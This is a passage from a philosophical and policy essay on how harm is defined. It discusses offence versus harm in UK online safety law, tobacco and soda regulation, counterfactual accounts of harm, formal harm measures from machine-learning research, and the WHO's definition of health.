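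The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no historical evidence that societies disintegrate when people depart from accepted sexual morals in private. He compared the idea to the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Hart also considered whether Devlin meant that a society consists of its shared morality. If so, any moral change would replace one society with another, and "disintegration" would mean only that people had changed their minds. Parliament adopted the Wolfenden Report's main recommendation for England and Wales in 1967. British society changed greatly afterwards but did not disintegrate.

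Without Hart's demand for evidence, Devlin's argument has almost no limit, because a majority could treat anything that disgusted it as a threat to social cohesion. It would also let the law regulate private conduct that Feinberg's offence principle leaves alone.

### The "legal but harmful" dispute

In 2021 the British government tried to write the distinction between offence and harm into a draft Online Safety Bill. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risks of legal content that was "harmful to adults" and state in their terms of service how they would deal with it. The test for such content, quoted in Carnegie UK Trust's *How is legal but harmful defined and addressed?*, was whether it posed a material risk of a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities". Like Feinberg's test, it discounted unusual sensitivity. Caroline Dinenage,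 then the digital minister, told a parliamentary committee that the aim was not to prevent adults from being offended.

The draft Bill did not specify how bad an impact had to be. Carnegie UK Trust, a charity that had pressed for regulation, did not want regulators to adopt the courts' usual requirement of a recognised psychiatric illness, which it thought too strict to be of much use. But it wanted Parliament, or failing that the regulator, to set a threshold. It also pointed out that a platform could "deal with" harmful content by deciding to do nothing.

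The adult duty was fairly weak as written, but free-speech groups worried that companies facing large fines might delete doubtful posts to be safe. In November 2022 the government accepted this objection. Its press release, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, announced that ministers would remove the duties concerning legal content harmful to adults.

Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, also dropped a planned criminal offence of sending messages intended to cause at least "serious distress" without a reasonable excuse. She feared it would criminalise speech merely because someone found it offensive. But the government then kept older laws it had planned to repeal, and one of these still makes it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public network, even if the message causes no harm.

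Critics on both sides objected. LBC's *Government accused of ‘watering down’ Online Safety Bill* (2022) quotes Ian Russell, whose teenage daughter Molly died after seeing a great deal of self-harm content online, as saying he could see the removal of a whole clause only as a watering down. Open Rights Group's *Changes to Online Safety Bill embed power of tech companies* complained that companies could still restrict whatever they liked, and that the state would now make them enforce their own terms.

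Parliament's 2023 law left adults with some control over what they see. Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act*, a law firm's guide, lists the legal content this covers: material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and material that abuses people or incites hatred on grounds such as race or religion. The largest services must offer tools that help adults avoid it. According to Wired-GOV's *Ofcom's Additional Duties for Category 1 Services*, the regulator Ofcom consulted in 2026 on how services such as Facebook, TikTok and X should do this, and nobody will have to use the tools. In Feinberg's terms, Parliament made the offence easier to avoid instead of deciding that it was harm. It did make one part of the old category, encouraging serious self-harm, a crime.

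For children, the *Online Safety Act 2023* kept a legal category of harmful content, in three tiers. Platforms must prevent children of any age from encountering the worst material, including pornography and content that promotes suicide or eating disorders. They must take proportionate steps to protect children in at-risk age groups from a second list of content, which includes bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts. The third tier covers any other kind of content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, but excludes risks from the content's financial impact or from unsafe goods.

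This open-ended tier lets regulators respond to dangers that Parliament did not foresee. In October 2026, Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) recommended moving two kinds of content from the open-ended tier to the second list. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) describes them as body stigma, which shames particular body types or features, and depression content, which glorifies or romanticises despair. Platforms currently need to assess the risk of such content only if they have already identified it on their service, but they will have to look for it if the government accepts the recommendation.

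Ofcom already regarded both kinds as harmful, so this change would expand the response to them rather than the concept of harm. Unlike drift, it would be public and deliberate. But the definitions will be hard to apply, since a teenager's poem about wanting to disappear might romanticise despair or simply describe it. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, expects platforms to need more human moderators. Ofcom must review the categories at least every three years and could in principle recommend removing some, though its first review recommended only additions.

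There is little evidence that the existing rules work. Biometric Update's *Ofcom wants body stigma, depression content added to UK Online Safety Act* reports that the share of children who encountered harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months after the duties took effect in July 2025. Platforms may have done too little. If children decide for themselves what counts as harmful, they may also have begun to report milder posts as the worst became rarer, though nobody has tested this. The government plans to avoid having to classify posts by barring under-16s from social media. The ban is expected to start in spring 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update*.

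### Bystanders and unhealthy habits

Arguments about unhealthy habits often begin with the harm to other people's health. This worked well for smoking, because doctors had strong evidence that second-hand smoke causes disease. When England banned smoking in pubs and other indoor workplaces in 2007, ministers could defend the ban as protecting the health of bar staff, who breathed the smoke all day.

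The evidence of harm from second-hand smoke is weaker outdoors, where smoke disperses quickly, but in February 2026 the government began consulting on extending smoke-free rules to certain outdoor places and creating vape-free places. The case for smoke-free rules is stronger at a playground or a hospital entrance, where children or sick people gather close to smokers, than in an open field.

Drinking harms bystanders through drunk driving and violence, but laws against these can punish offenders without restricting people who drink quietly at home. Poor diet and gaming rarely harm other people directly, apart from extreme cases in which a parent neglects a child. The bystander argument therefore applies only to conduct that puts someone else at risk. It supports rules about where, when and near whom people may do something, but offers little support for rules against the habit itself.

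### Addiction and lost choice

If a habit destroys the ability to choose, restricting it may protect people's freedom. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, argues in the government press release *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) that cigarettes take choice away. The release also says that three-quarters of smokers wish they had never started. Feinberg accepted a version of this argument, known as soft paternalism, which allows the state to stop someone from harming himself when his choice is not really voluntary.

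Addiction usually weakens control without removing it, and many people do stop smoking: Britain has more former smokers than current ones. People can also regret a choice they made freely. But cigarettes are unusually hard to try safely. In 2018 Max Birge and colleagues pooled surveys and estimated that more than two-thirds of people who try a cigarette become daily smokers, at least temporarily. The surveys relied on people's memories, which may have inflated the figure, though even half would be very high.

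The same reasoning covers far fewer drinkers. England has roughly 600,000 dependent drinkers among tens of millions of adults who drink. The World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder, but only when a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other activities and continues despite the damage, normally for at least a year. Most players are far from meeting these criteria. Researchers still disagree about whether food can be addictive. Psychology papers now use the word "addiction" for gaming and the internet, so an official who relied on the word instead of the diagnostic criteria could intervene in many ordinary hobbies.

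This argument applies only to people who have lost control or are at high risk of losing it. It justifies treatment and protection for problem gamblers more easily than it justifies a ban on betting for everyone.

### Who pays for smokers and obese people?

People often say that smokers harm everyone else by costing the health service money. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The habit makes people ill.
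2. Over their lifetimes, people with the habit therefore cost the health system more than they would have done otherwise.
3. Other people pay the difference through taxes or insurance premiums.
4. Making other people pay is a way of harming them.
5. Restricting the habit is a justified way to prevent that harm.

The claim about illness is plainly true of smoking, but the claim about lifetime costs is much less certain, because smokers die earlier and most people need a great deal of medical care in old age.

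In 1997, Jan Barendregt and colleagues compared the health care costs of smokers and non-smokers in the Netherlands. At a given age, smokers' care cost up to 40% more. But if nobody smoked, total costs would be 7% higher for men and 4% higher for women than in the existing mix of smokers and non-smokers, because more people would survive to ages when care is expensive. If all smokers quit at once, the health system would save money at first, but after about 15 years it would spend more than before.

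In 2008 Pieter van Baal and colleagues also used Dutch data to simulate the lifetime costs of three groups from the age of 20. The healthy group neither smoked nor was overweight.

| Group | Further years of life expected at 20 | Lifetime health costs |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 64.4 | €281,000 |
| Obese | 59.9 | €250,000 |
| Smokers | 57.4 | €220,000 |

The healthy group cost €31,000 more per person than the obese group and €61,000 more than smokers. These totals count a euro spent sixty years from now as equal to one spent today. Discounting future spending would make the differences smaller, since the extra costs of healthy people come late in life. The figures also exclude sick pay and lost tax revenue, which count against smokers, and pensions, which count in their favour.

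A 2012 Finnish study by Jari Tiihonen and colleagues included more of the public budget. It followed 1,976 middle-aged men for 27 years. Smokers cost more for each year they were alive but died 8.6 years earlier on average, and so claimed much less in pensions. Overall, each smoker left public finances about €133,800 better off than a non-smoker did. The balance favoured not smoking only when the researchers assigned a money value to the years of healthy life that smokers lost. That loss is a good reason to discourage smoking, but most of it falls on the smoker himself, so including it makes the argument about his own good rather than other people's money.

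The cost argument is stronger for drinking than for smoking. Willard Manning and colleagues calculated in 1989 that the taxes American smokers paid at the time probably covered the costs they imposed on others, while alcohol taxes covered only about half of what drinkers cost others. Much of the difference came from drunk drivers who killed other people, a harm the bystander argument already covers.

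Even where a habit does cost others money, paying more tax is probably not a harm in Feinberg's sense. Taxpayers have an interest in keeping their money, but someone who needs treatment does not obviously violate their rights by accepting care that the state has promised him. If any call on the common budget is a harm, then so is having a disabled child, and living to 95 is among the most serious harms. The last premise is also weak, since a tax equal to the extra cost would repay everyone else without forbidding anything. When researchers calculate the costs, the argument often applies to people other than those it was meant to target.

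### New York's limit on large sodas

In September 2012, New York City's Board of Health voted to stop restaurants, cinemas, stadiums and food carts from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 US fluid ounces (about 470 ml). Mayor Michael Bloomberg had proposed the rule to reduce obesity. The rule still allowed customers to buy two cups or get a refill. It did not cover many convenience stores, which the board did not regulate, so a customer who couldn't buy a large soda in a cinema might be able to buy one in a shop next door.

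None of the three arguments about habits fits the rule well. Drinking a large soda does not harm people nearby. It is uncertain whether sugar is addictive, and the Dutch figures cast doubt on the claim that obese people cost more over a lifetime. Supporters relied mainly on evidence that people drink more from larger containers, often without noticing. This is a respectable reason for helping people drink less, but it concerns the drinker's own good, as some defenders admitted. The philosopher Sarah Conly openly defended this kind of paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013).

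A judge blocked the soda rule the day before it was due to take effect in March 2013, and New York's highest court ruled against the city in 2014. The court held that the board had exceeded its powers, because balancing health against personal autonomy and economic interests was a task for elected legislators. It did not decide whether sugary drinks were harmful enough to restrict. It contrasted the rule with the city's earlier ban on lead paint in homes, where the danger was direct and the interference with autonomy minimal.

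### Britain's generational tobacco ban

Elected legislators passed the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027 it will be illegal in the UK to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, whatever age they reach. Smoking remains legal. When announcing the law, ministers justified it by citing second-hand smoke, addiction and the burden on the National Health Service.

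Only the argument from addiction comes close to justifying a lifelong ban. A rule about where people smoke would protect bystanders without one, and the claim about NHS costs faces the problems already described. Lewis Silkin's *Under-18 Sales Ban Extended To Nicotine Products And All Vapes* (2026) notes that the ban also covers herbal smoking products and cigarette papers. Herbal products normally contain no nicotine, so addiction does not explain their inclusion. Other possible reasons are that their smoke is harmful to breathe and that a ban with fewer exceptions may be easier to enforce.

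The rule also treats adults unequally. In 2040, a man born in December 2008 will be able to buy cigarettes while his wife, born a month later, will not. *Dospělost už nestačí*, an article on the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, summarises a reply by Johannes Kniess, a researcher at Newcastle. He argues that the younger group loses the freedom to buy tobacco but gains freedom through a lower risk of addiction, so the law does not simply disadvantage them. This is convincing for a teenager but less so for a woman of 45 who wants to try a cigar. Very few people start smoking at that age, though, so the ban is a small loss to people her age.

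The expected benefits come slowly. Rigley, in *Last generation of smokers*, reports government estimates that the policy will prevent about 154,800 deaths in England by 2100. ASH, a charity that campaigned for the law, puts current deaths from smoking in England at around 60,000 a year in *New year, new smokefree future*, so the estimate equals fewer than three years of deaths at the current rate. The figure is this low partly because smoking was already declining, and partly because smoking usually kills late in life and the oldest people covered by the ban will not turn 65 until 2074. No country has had such a ban long enough to test the forecast. New Zealand passed one in 2022 but repealed it in 2024 before it took effect.

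The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026) reports that Ireland is considering a similar rule, and Aktuálně.cz raises the possibility that alcohol or gambling could come next. Legislators who relied only on addiction would have to show that most people who try drinking or gambling become addicted, which would be hard, but those who relied on cost or the burden on the health service would not need to show this.

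### A mountaineer and an argument at dinner

Almost everyone thinks adults should be free to climb mountains and quarrel over dinner. An argument for intervention that would forbid either activity needs a further limit.

| Route to harm | Mountaineering | An argument at dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological injury | A climber's death may make relatives ill | Only as part of sustained abuse |
| Damage to a group's standing | No | Not usually, because it is private |
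| Damage to social cohesion | Only if most people came to find it disgusting | Yes, if a guest's opinions disgust most people |
| Harm to bystanders | Yes, to rescuers | Rarely, though children may be listening |
| Addiction | For a few climbers, perhaps | No |
| Cost to shared budgets | Yes, for rescue and treatment | No |

Mountaineering is a problem for several of these arguments. A climber who dies sets back an interest of the parents who love him, much as the hit-and-run driver did in Feinberg's example. But the climber does not wrong them, because they have no right to keep an adult son at home. Volunteers carry out most mountain rescues in England and Wales, and they accept the danger knowingly, so Feinberg's rule about consent applies. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) states that, under this rule, conduct cannot wrongfully harm someone who has fully consented to it.

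The addiction argument might apply to a few climbers. Robert Heirene and colleagues interviewed eight rock climbers in 2016, and the more skilled ones described cravings and low moods when they could not climb. Eight interviews establish very little, though, and missing something one loves is not a disorder. The cost argument clearly applies to mountaineering, since a helicopter rescue and months of treatment for a broken spine are expensive. Anyone who would restrict smoking because of its cost has to explain why mountaineering should not be restricted too. Parliament's rule on dangerous stunts avoids this problem because it covers only online content that encourages stunts "highly likely" to cause serious injury, and ordinary mountaineering does not carry that level of risk.

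A test of injury would mostly protect the dinner argument, and Waldron's argument does not apply to it because the guests are not putting up signs in the street. The law differs within Britain. In England and Wales, the offence of using words to stir up racial hatred does not apply to words spoken inside a home if only people in that or another home can hear them. Scotland's newer hate crime law, in force since April 2024, has no such exception. The conduct must still be threatening or abusive, or insulting in the case of race, and must be intended to stir up hatred or, in the case of race, likely to do so. An ordinary row about immigration would therefore not qualify.

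## Missed benefits as harm

People who argue that smoking or an offensive T-shirt does harm can point to something bad that somebody suffers, even when the causal link is weak. A missed benefit can be called harm even when nothing bad happens to anyone. A musical pupil who never gets the chance of lessons loses nothing she had, and she may never find out what she could have done. Anyone who calls this harm is comparing her life with a better one she might have led. Philosophers have built a theory of harm on such comparisons, and computer scientists have turned it into formulas. In both, whether something counts as harm depends heavily on which other life one chooses.

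### Better off without it

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and the size of the harm is the difference. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this more exactly as a comparison between the person's actual life and her life in the closest possible world without the event, the one that otherwise differs least from ours. The account concerns overall harm. A vaccination that hurts for a day and prevents a fatal illness is bad in one respect but leaves the patient better off, so it does not harm her overall.

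The counterfactual account has several strengths. It explains how a painless death harms someone who feels nothing, since he loses years he would have enjoyed. It treats a rival's push and a falling boulder alike if they do the same damage, whereas Feinberg's condition for the criminal law also required a wrong. It covers losses that leave the victim well off, such as the theft of half a lottery prize. It also gives the right answer about some missed benefits. In one of Hanna's examples, a thief steals medicine on its way to a patient, who dies without it. He takes nothing she already had, yet he clearly harms her. Counterfactual accounts are still dominant, according to the doctoral student Adam Wingårdh's LSE abstract *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), although he objects to them.

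### The golf clubs

The best-known objections to this account come from "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), an article by the philosopher Ben Bradley. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. The account implies that keeping the clubs was a harm to Robin, who would have gained from receiving them. Bradley found this implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone is not harming him. Philosophers call this the problem of omission.

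Bradley's other objection concerns preemption. In his example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that it did not harm him. The account therefore seems to count some harmless events as harms and to exclude some obvious ones. Bradley concluded that moral theory would do better without the notion of harm.

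One reply to the omission problem is that the counterfactual comparative account counts fewer failures to benefit as harms than Bradley thought. Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), argued that we tend to see harm when someone stops a better outcome that was already on its way, and only a failure to benefit when someone would have had to step in to produce it. Hanna similarly points out that Batman does not harm Robin every time he fails to benefit him. Suppose Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. The closest world without that decision may be one in which the idea never occurred to him, and Robin is no better off there.

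Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin in the golf club case, provided Batman would otherwise have handed over the clubs. The Joker seems to harm Robin by depriving him of a present. But the Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, and Batman's change of mind affects Robin in the same way, so if one of them harms Robin, the other does too. Hanna thinks the harm is tiny, and that people deny it because they are reluctant to call an act harmful unless they also think it wrong. He adds that anyone who disagrees could keep the account and count only losses above a certain size.

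The argument is good, but it oddly implies that a miser who never thinks of giving Robin anything does him no harm, while a generous man who buys him a present and then changes his mind does. The same reasoning applies more strongly to institutions, because they often have a settled practice of helping. If a council gives free music lessons to every child who applies but turns one away by mistake, she gets lessons in the closest world without the mistake.

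Hanna admits that this account conflicts in some cases with the common view that harm has special moral importance, so that we have strong and perhaps overriding reasons to prevent it. Hanna suggests that the view may be false. A philosopher can consistently say that missed presents are harms and that some harms matter very little. But institutional rules usually give harm a fixed importance and require somebody to act whenever a case counts as harm. An institution that adopts the wider definition and keeps its old rules will treat missed presents as seriously as injuries.

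Other philosophers have found Hanna's defence inadequate. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in another article called *Harm*, argues that omission and preemption cause trouble for the same reason. Supporters present the account as neutral between theories of wellbeing, but she thinks people rely on unstated views about wellbeing whenever they judge a case. Few people can compare a case about golf clubs with one about life-saving medicine without thinking about how much each benefit matters.

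Neil Feit defends the account, and in "Harming by Failing to Benefit" (2019) he accepts that a person can harm someone by failing to benefit him. To handle preemption, he has proposed that the heart attack and the cannonball harm Batman together, though neither does so alone. Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg argued in "The Preemption Problem" (2019) that none of the proposed repairs works. They later offered a different analysis, in which an event harms someone if it has a negative influence on his wellbeing. On that view, Batman need not harm Robin by keeping the clubs, since Robin's life stays as it was. But people may apply this notion of influence differently to hard cases.

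### One life and six baselines

Suppose that Martin's life stands at 60 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100. His sister Ruth could raise it to 90 by choosing his job, flat and diet for him. Assume for now that these figures are correct and include everything that matters to Martin. The table shows how much harm Ruth does him under six baselines if she makes these choices for him and if she doesn't.

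| Baseline | Level | Harm if Ruth leaves him alone | Harm if she arranges his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| His earlier state | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| His life if Ruth had never existed | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The life of a typical neighbour | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| What Ruth would have done, had she not changed her mind | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| The best available outcome | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Complete wellbeing | 100 | 40 | 10 |

The facts about Martin and Ruth are the same in every row, so two people who agree on all of them can still disagree about whether Ruth harmed her brother by staying at home.

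The two baselines at 60 agree here only because Martin's life is stable. If he is ill and will fall to 40 unless someone helps, leaving him alone harms him by 20 compared with his earlier state, but not at all compared with a world without Ruth. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline, which compares a person's state with an earlier one. This works well for broken arms but badly for children, because a neglected child may read no worse at nine than at seven and still have been badly harmed. English courts avoid this problem by comparing the child with a similar child, much like the third row of Martin's table.

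The best available outcome is the most demanding baseline that people can reach. Suppose Ruth could find Martin an ideal job that would raise him from 60 to 90, but finds him a good job that raises him to 80. By this baseline she has harmed him by 10, although he is 20 better off.

### When preventing harm means maximising wellbeing

If the baseline is the best available outcome, the harm that an action does is

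harm(action) = W(best) − W(action)

where W is the person's wellbeing. W(best) is the same whatever Ruth does, so the only way to reduce the harm is to raise W(action), and every point of wellbeing gained removes exactly one point of harm. "Minimise harm" and "maximise wellbeing" are then the same instruction. This remains true if Ruth is uncertain and works with averages. It also remains true for a whole town if she adds everyone's scores together.

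The other baselines do not have this effect. If Ruth must only keep Martin from falling below his earlier state, leaving him alone is enough. An official with a mandate to prevent harm could likewise stop once nobody was worse off than before. If the baseline were the best available outcome, she would have to continue until no improvement was possible. The difference is easy to overlook because both mandates can be worded the same way.

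A good score would arguably already include the value of running one's own life. If Martin hates having his sister choose his flat, his arranged life may be worth only 55, and leaving him alone is best. Counting independence in this way would protect many people, but it protects Martin only if Ruth measures his independence correctly, and only until the other advantages outweigh it. Mill's rule protects adults more firmly, because it holds however much they would gain from being coerced.

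### Harm as a formula

In 2022 two teams of researchers defined harm mathematically, partly so that software which recommends treatments or manages money could take it into account. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, began with the counterfactual comparative account. Their formula, written here for a finite list of possible outcomes, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

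The decision-maker took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. We compare a with the default action, ā. U is how good an outcome is for the person affected. For each outcome y* that the default might have produced, we take how much better it would have been than the actual outcome, or zero if it would have been no better. We multiply this by the probability that the default would have produced y*, given what actually happened, and add up the products.

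Richens and colleagues illustrate the idea with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the researchers say doctors systematically prefer the first. If the default is no treatment, the formula gives Treatment 1 a harm of zero, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

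They proved several results. An action's average benefit minus its average harm equals the difference in average wellbeing between that action and the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both come to 0.3. Anyone who looks only at the average will find nothing to choose between them. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

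V = U − λh

Here λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. They proved that someone who maximises the average of V, with λ above zero, never does needless harm. "Needless" means that another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and less harmful.

One of their theorems concerns rules that score only actions and outcomes, without considering what would have happened otherwise. Under fairly mild conditions, every such rule will recommend needless harm in some possible environment. For example, a hospital could add an extra penalty for deaths after Treatment 2, but if the disease or the drugs changed so that Treatment 1 became the one that killed people, the penalty would apply to the wrong treatment. The theorem does not establish how often such changes occur.

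The researchers applied the penalty to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with taking no drug as the default. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the average improvement in symptoms.

### What the default action decides

All these proofs hold for any default action. The formula always assigns zero harm to the default action, however badly it turns out. Leaving Martin alone harms him by 0 if that is Ruth's default, but by 30 if her default is to arrange his life.

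The choice matters more when there is risk. Suppose Ruth's plan has an 80% chance of raising Martin to 100 and a 20% chance of reducing him to 50, so the average is still 90. Let λ be 20, well below the highest value Richens and colleagues tried for the drug.

| Default action | Average V if Ruth leaves him alone | Average V if she arranges his life |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 60 | 90 − 20 × 2 = 50 |
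| Arrange his life | 60 − 20 × 32 = −580 | 90 |

With the first default, the plan's average harm is 2 points, because Martin has a 20% chance of losing ten, and Ruth should leave him alone. With the second, leaving him alone has an average harm of 32 points, because he misses an 80% chance of gaining 40. A stronger aversion to harm makes Ruth more reluctant to intervene in the first case and more determined to intervene in the second.

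Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard the freedom to choose it as an advantage. They argue that ordinary questions usually imply one. A doctor who ignores clinical guidelines harms the patient, but a passer-by who offers no treatment does not, because nobody expected her to. A shop assistant who refuses to hand over golf clubs harms a customer who has already paid for them. These judgements are sensible, but they depend on prior beliefs about who owes what to whom, which the formula cannot supply. It also cannot settle what it means to allow harm "through inaction", the phrase used in Isaac Asimov's fictional law for robots.

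Later researchers have chosen various defaults. *Russian roulette* (2024) sets out a version of "first do no harm" in which losses and gains are measured from the status quo and a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a computer's advice with the same expert working alone, so the advice can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), counts inaction and missed opportunities as harms, but only when they result from an agent's failure to perform its intended function. The default is the agent's assigned task, much like the customer's payment for the clubs.

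### A default level instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, objected to measuring harm against a default action. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. The obvious default is what the doctor did, so the formula gives a harm of zero, though she clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that asking whether the drug itself caused harm implies a different default, which is no drug.

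Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing, d. Roughly, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than d and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. *Quantifying Harm*, by the same three researchers, gives the amount:

harm = max{0, min(d, u′) − u}

In this formula, u is how good the actual outcome is, u′ is how good the alternative is, and the harm is the largest value the formula gives for any alternative. Ruth has left Martin at 60, so a default level of 60 gives no harm, 75 gives 15, and 90 gives 30. A default level of 100 also gives 30, because withholding an improvement that no available action could have produced does not harm Martin.

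The default level distinguishes the golf clubs case from a similar one in which Batman does not tip his waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default includes the tip, so Batman harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he does not harm the waiter. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default level and say that reasonable people can disagree about it.

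If the baseline for harm depends on what people can normally expect, it will rise as life improves. In 1995 it was ordinary for a family to have no internet access, but today most people would say that children in such a family are missing something. A school could keep the same definition of harm for thirty years and still count many more missed benefits as harm by the end.

The two teams also disagree about the treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare each patient's outcome with all the alternatives, not only with no treatment.

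| Method | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, default of no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |
| Simple comparison with each patient's best option | 16% | 16% |

Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die. Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them, so 16% of all patients missed a benefit. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and Beckers and colleagues count all of them as harmed, apparently because their theory of causation is designed to handle preemption. Under that theory, the drug causes the death even when the disease would have killed the patient anyway, as with Batman's heart attack.

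The last row is calculated from the same figures, assuming that a patient's response to one treatment does not predict the response to the other. It confirms that the two treatments are equally harmful when measured against the best available outcome, because they save equal numbers of patients. This baseline therefore misses the difference that doctors care about.

Richens and colleagues argue that medicine does not usually measure harm in this way. When one drug works less well than another, we normally call it less beneficial, and call it harmful only if it is worse than no treatment. They also show that the omission problem returns in a new form. Suppose Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared to if Alice had given him her golf clubs. The robbery counts as a harm only if the default level is higher than Bob's position after it. With that default, Alice has also harmed Bob by keeping her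 clubs, even though she knew nothing about Eve and owed him nothing.

### Harm in a circle

Some definitions of harm count how many people an action leaves worse off, but not by how much. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found that these definitions can rank treatment A as less harmful than B, B as less harmful than C, and C as less harmful than A. Their example uses hypothetical tuberculosis trials with six outcomes, numbered from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

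| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for five-sixths |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for one-sixth |

A doctor switches treatments whenever a new one would help at least as many patients as it would harm, compared with standard care. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, so she adopts them. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, so she switches again. But at least two-thirds of her patients would now do better with no treatment. Both changes passed her test because standard care, the baseline for comparison, changed after the first switch.

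Richens and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it weighs the size of gains and losses. If λ is zero or more, a doctor who maximised V would switch only to a treatment whose average result is at least as good. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop comparisons of what would have happened to each patient and call a treatment harmful if its average result is worse than that of standard care. Ranking treatments by their averages cannot produce a circle, but it also cannot distinguish the drug that kills a fifth of patients from the one that kills nobody, which the formula was written to do.

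Every counterfactual measure is also difficult to apply, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) identifies this as the main limitation of the approach. Even a perfect trial of the strong antibiotics could show only that they help somewhere between half and two-thirds of patients. Missed benefits are harder still to verify, because often nobody has tried the alternative on anyone similar. If Ruth leaves Martin alone, neither of them will find out whether she could have raised him to 90, even if she is sure of it.

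### Complete wellbeing

The World Health Organization's 1946 constitution defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being" and not merely the absence of disease. Its founders had good reason to go beyond disease, because the broader definition gave mental health equal standing with physical health and covered the effects of poverty and isolation on how people live.

The problem with the definition is the word "complete". The philosopher Daniel Callahan objected in 1973 that the definition turned almost every kind of unhappiness into a medical matter. In 2011 Machteld Huber and colleagues repeated in the BMJ the criticism that it would leave most people unhealthy most of the time. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study estimated that only about 4% of the world's population had no health problem in 2013. They counted diseases and injuries, including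 minor ones such as tooth decay, so even fewer people could have met the 1946 standard. Huber and colleagues proposed to think of health as the ability to adapt and to manage one's own life in the face of difficulties. A woman with well-controlled diabetes could be healthy in this sense, and so could Martin at 60.

The founders were defining health, not harm, and a person can fall short of complete wellbeing without anyone having harmed him. But an organisation with a mandate to protect health easily comes to treat the definition as a baseline for harm. Complete wellbeing is the last baseline in Martin's table, and by that measure he is still 10 points short after Ruth has done everything she can.

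The constitution also contains less demanding standards. It declares a right to the "highest attainable" standard of health, which resembles the best available outcome, and it makes governments responsible for providing "adequate" health and social measures. A government that aimed for adequate measures might decide it had already done enough for Martin at 60, while one that aimed for the highest attainable standard would have to consider Ruth's plan.

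## Does a wider definition lead to more intervention?

A government that measured Martin against the best available outcome would have a reason to interfere in his life, but it would also need legal powers, money and willing officials. The evidence is mixed on whether these follow from a wider definition, as critics usually assume. People who define harm broadly tend to favour more punishment and more treatment, but a broad definition can also make the harm seem trivial, and institutions sometimes decide to act before they have identified a harm.

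### When every side claims harm

In November 1998, voters in fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods closed their local liquor stores and bars. Mayor Richard Daley denied that this was an attempt at prohibition and instead talked about home values, children and the quality of life. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) took the closures as one sign of a change in how Americans argued about conduct they had once simply called immoral.

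His argument starts from the dispute between Hart and Devlin. Hart treated harm as necessary but not sufficient for prohibition, so the principle was useful mainly for excluding cases.

According to Harcourt, from about 1980 people who wanted prohibitions stopped attacking the harm principle and began arguing that the conduct they wanted to prohibit caused harm. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography harmed the women who appeared in it, women assaulted by its consumers, and women generally, by shaping how men saw them. James Q. Wilson and George Kelling's "broken windows" theory linked minor disorder, including prostitution and loitering, to muggings and other serious crime. Officials in San Francisco and New York who moved to close gay bathhouses gave AIDS, rather than immorality, as their reason.

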